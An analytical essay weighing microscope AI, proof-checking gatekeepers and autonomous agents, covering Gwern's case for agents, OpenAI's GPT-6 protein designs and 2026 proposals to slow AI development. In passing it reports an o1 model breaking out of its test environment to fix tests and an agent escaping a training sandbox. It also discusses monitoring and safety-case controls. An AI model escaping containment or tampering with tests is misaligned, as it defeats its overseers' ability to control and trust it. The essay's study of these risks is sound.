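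Performance is harder for a gatekeeper because it can approve only what people can describe mathematically, which includes much of software but very little of persuasion. It will also block some safe actions because it lacks proof that they are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's stricter plan, to replace neural networks with verified code, would probably fail the training test today because nobody knows how to extract such code from a large model.

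### Why agents might always win

The best-known argument for agents is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI supplies information and leaves the actions to people. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools economically and also become more intelligent than them.

The economic argument for agents starts from the idea that people want results. Someone who opens a map application wants to reach their destination, and directions are only a means to that. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows the work down, which matters more as AI improves. Gwern relies here on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the total time.

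Suppose an AI system takes nine hours to write a report and a person takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check would save only 10% of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes, and dropping the check makes the whole job 12 times faster. Someone using microscope AI would need much longer than an hour, because studying a network is harder than checking a report.

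The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

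Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a material fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a researcher wants to find that temperature to within one degree. An agent that chooses its own tests can halve the remaining range each time, so it needs ten tests. A model that receives results from randomly chosen temperatures would typically need about 2,000. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

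This second argument is weaker against microscope AI than it looks, because Gwern defines action broadly enough to include how a network selects which words to attend to and an automated search for a better network design. A pure predictor can have both and still never act on the world. But it can't run its own experiments, which is a serious handicap in games, robotics and programming, where an agent can try thousands of things in an hour. This matters less for hospital records, where even an agent would have to wait months to see whether patients recover.

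The economic argument has held up better. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. It also says that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, even if its developers wanted a tool. For instance, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

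### When people can afford to be slow

Olah mostly agreed with Gwern. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and was mainly counting on other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release. But Olah still hoped the field might change. Researchers without access to huge computers might turn to interpretability, and neuroscientists and systems biologists already had many of the right skills. Olah had also founded a journal, *Distill*, to give academic credit for explaining models instead of setting benchmark records.

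Hubinger's main reply to the economic argument is that some valuable work consists of a few important decisions. A health ministry that spends six months choosing a vaccination policy has time for someone to study a model for a week. Human decision-makers may even be more valuable in such work, since other people may find it easier to negotiate with them.

Hubinger's examples were running a company and doing AI research. The second now looks weaker, because AI research involves some big choices but also an enormous amount of programming and experimentation, which agents can do. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher as part of the first of the company's three main goals.

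The leading developers might also accept the disadvantage of forgoing agents. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* suggests that if the largest coalition had excellent interpretability tools and a strong lead, it could use only microscope AI for quite some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to align agents. Neither condition holds in 2026. The tools are far from excellent, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

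Developers' recent sacrifices for safety give some idea of how much they can give up. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and described the competitive disadvantage as real (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. These sacrifices are substantial, but the companies made them so that they could keep building agents, and giving up agents would mean losing much of what they sell.

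Governments could change that calculation by taxing, restricting or banning agents. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. *llms as a planning overhang* doubts that restricting agents while promoting language models as tools would work, because people would build agents anyway. Better tools might then make matters worse, since agents could use them to plan. Microscope AI might have the same effect, because an agent could read whatever people had learned from it and written down.

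### Protein designs that nobody had to explain

Researchers have tried harder to read knowledge out of models in biology than in any other field. In November 2026, OpenAI got results in biology without doing this. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code.

In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 had to design small proteins that bind to a given target, as many drugs do. For one target, IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how its protein might interact with the target, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this. Specialised models supplied the final sequences and helped select candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*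 (2026), notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, gave a success rate of 19%, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. In the second test, GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound.

A success rate of 11% is enough if testing is cheap. At that rate, a chemist who tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, and doesn't need to know why the others failed. Similarly, a proof assistant could accept Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without anyone looking inside the network.

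But success rates varied widely around the average. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 designs that bound a target called IL-17A and only one that bound another, TrkA. If each target had about 64 designs, the success rates were 28% and 1.6%, and 20 new designs for TrkA would have only a 27% chance of including at least one that binds. We can't tell from these counts why TrkA was so much harder, or how the model would do on a sixth target.

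OpenAI's account of what the model has learned is also based on the model's outputs. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes the company as writing that the models' "written reasoning and code suggest" they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. This is weak evidence about how a model arrives at a design, because its written reasoning can leave out much of what it computes. Nobody has extracted a general rule from the model about which surfaces proteins can bind, if it has learned one.

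An explanation would be more useful at the later stages of drug development. After a design binds its target, researchers still have to test whether it binds to anything else, stays stable, has the desired biological effect and is safe. Failure at these stages is also more serious, because a failed clinical trial can waste years rather than the one sample used in a binding test. If researchers learned from inspecting the model that a design worked for a reason that would also make it toxic, they could drop it before the trial. So far, though, the best results from reading models (a few chess concepts and a possible Alzheimer's marker) are much less useful to a drug company than 35 proteins that bind.

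The experiment gives some support to both Hubinger and Gwern. GPT-6.2 chose its own steps and ran its own code, but it didn't control the laboratory. When making and testing a protein takes much longer than designing it, a day of human review adds little to the total time. Gwern's argument is strongest when a person is the slowest part of the process, but in laboratory science the experiment is often slower.

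### Adding a check or giving up the agent

A company that wants a gatekeeper can keep its agent and use it to search for proofs. Each improvement in AI then makes the gatekeeper cheaper to run, and the proof checker doesn't have to become more intelligent as the agent improves. ARIA was counting on such improvements when it cancelled its grant for a specialist AI team.

Microscope AI probably gets harder as models improve, because a better predictor tends to have learned more. Researchers could gain more from studying it, but they would also have more to study. If a team can study 1% of this year's model and next year's contains twice as much, the same effort will cover 0.5%. AI agents could do more of the studying, but microscope AI would then depend on agents.

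Gatekeepers have a human bottleneck too, because people still have to check the world model and the specification. When an agent learns to do something new, the gatekeeper will block it until someone has extended both. If that takes three months and a competitor without a gatekeeper starts selling the new service at once, the company with the gatekeeper will be tempted to approve a specification that nobody has read carefully. The proof might then no longer rule out the harms that matter.

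A gatekeeper therefore competes best where a failure would hurt the customer. A bank might pay extra for software with a proof that outsiders can't read its accounts. The maker of a general chatbot has less reason to pay, because much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. It would probably accept the delay only if the law required it or its competitors agreed to do the same.

Microscope AI might do better as a supplement to agents than as a replacement. For example, engineers might learn from a predictive model how a power grid fails, confirm those findings by experiment and add them to the gatekeeper's world model. An agent could still make the minute-by-minute decisions about the grid, leaving the engineers time to study the predictive model.

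### Would the plans to slow AI down help?

In late 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies called for limits on their own industry. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. The November sequel sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) summarises in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

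- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block those with unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next.
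- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

None of these principles requires a mathematical proof, and none favours systems that can't act. Amodei writes that risks can never be zero but can become very small with the right choices. That is closer to Dalrymple and colleagues' limits on probability than to Tegmark's demand that harm be impossible, but Amodei would use assessments, tests and inspections to establish that the risk is small. A company could submit a proof as evidence, though it would apparently gain no legal advantage over one that submitted good test results.

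The waiting period could help microscope AI a little by slowing the use of agents in AI research. But the rule would depend on what a company did with a model, whether or not the model was an agent. If researchers found a better training method by examining a predictor, the rule might cover that too.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That would give companies a strong reason to invest in interpretability, but as a way to supervise agents rather than as an alternative to them.

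OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. This would be an awkward measure for microscope AI. A limit on perplexity would restrict microscopes that study text, which need the best predictor available, but developers can use reinforcement learning to make a model a much better agent without improving its predictions. The limit wouldn't obviously apply to a microscope for blood measurements or DNA, which has no text to predict. OpenAI hasn't proposed a figure for the first limit or decided who would enforce it.

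OpenAI's earlier proposal from September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would do more for both approaches. It would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument for safety of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI regards that as an aspiration because new abilities emerge unpredictably. Since the requirement concerns reinforcement learning, a company that only trained predictors might avoid it, which would make microscope AI slightly cheaper relative to agents.

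A proof could also form part of a safety case. A safety case for a training run needs an explanation of why the agent won't escape its sandbox, and OpenAI's pause in September followed such an escape. The work ARIA is funding on containing agents could supply part of that explanation.
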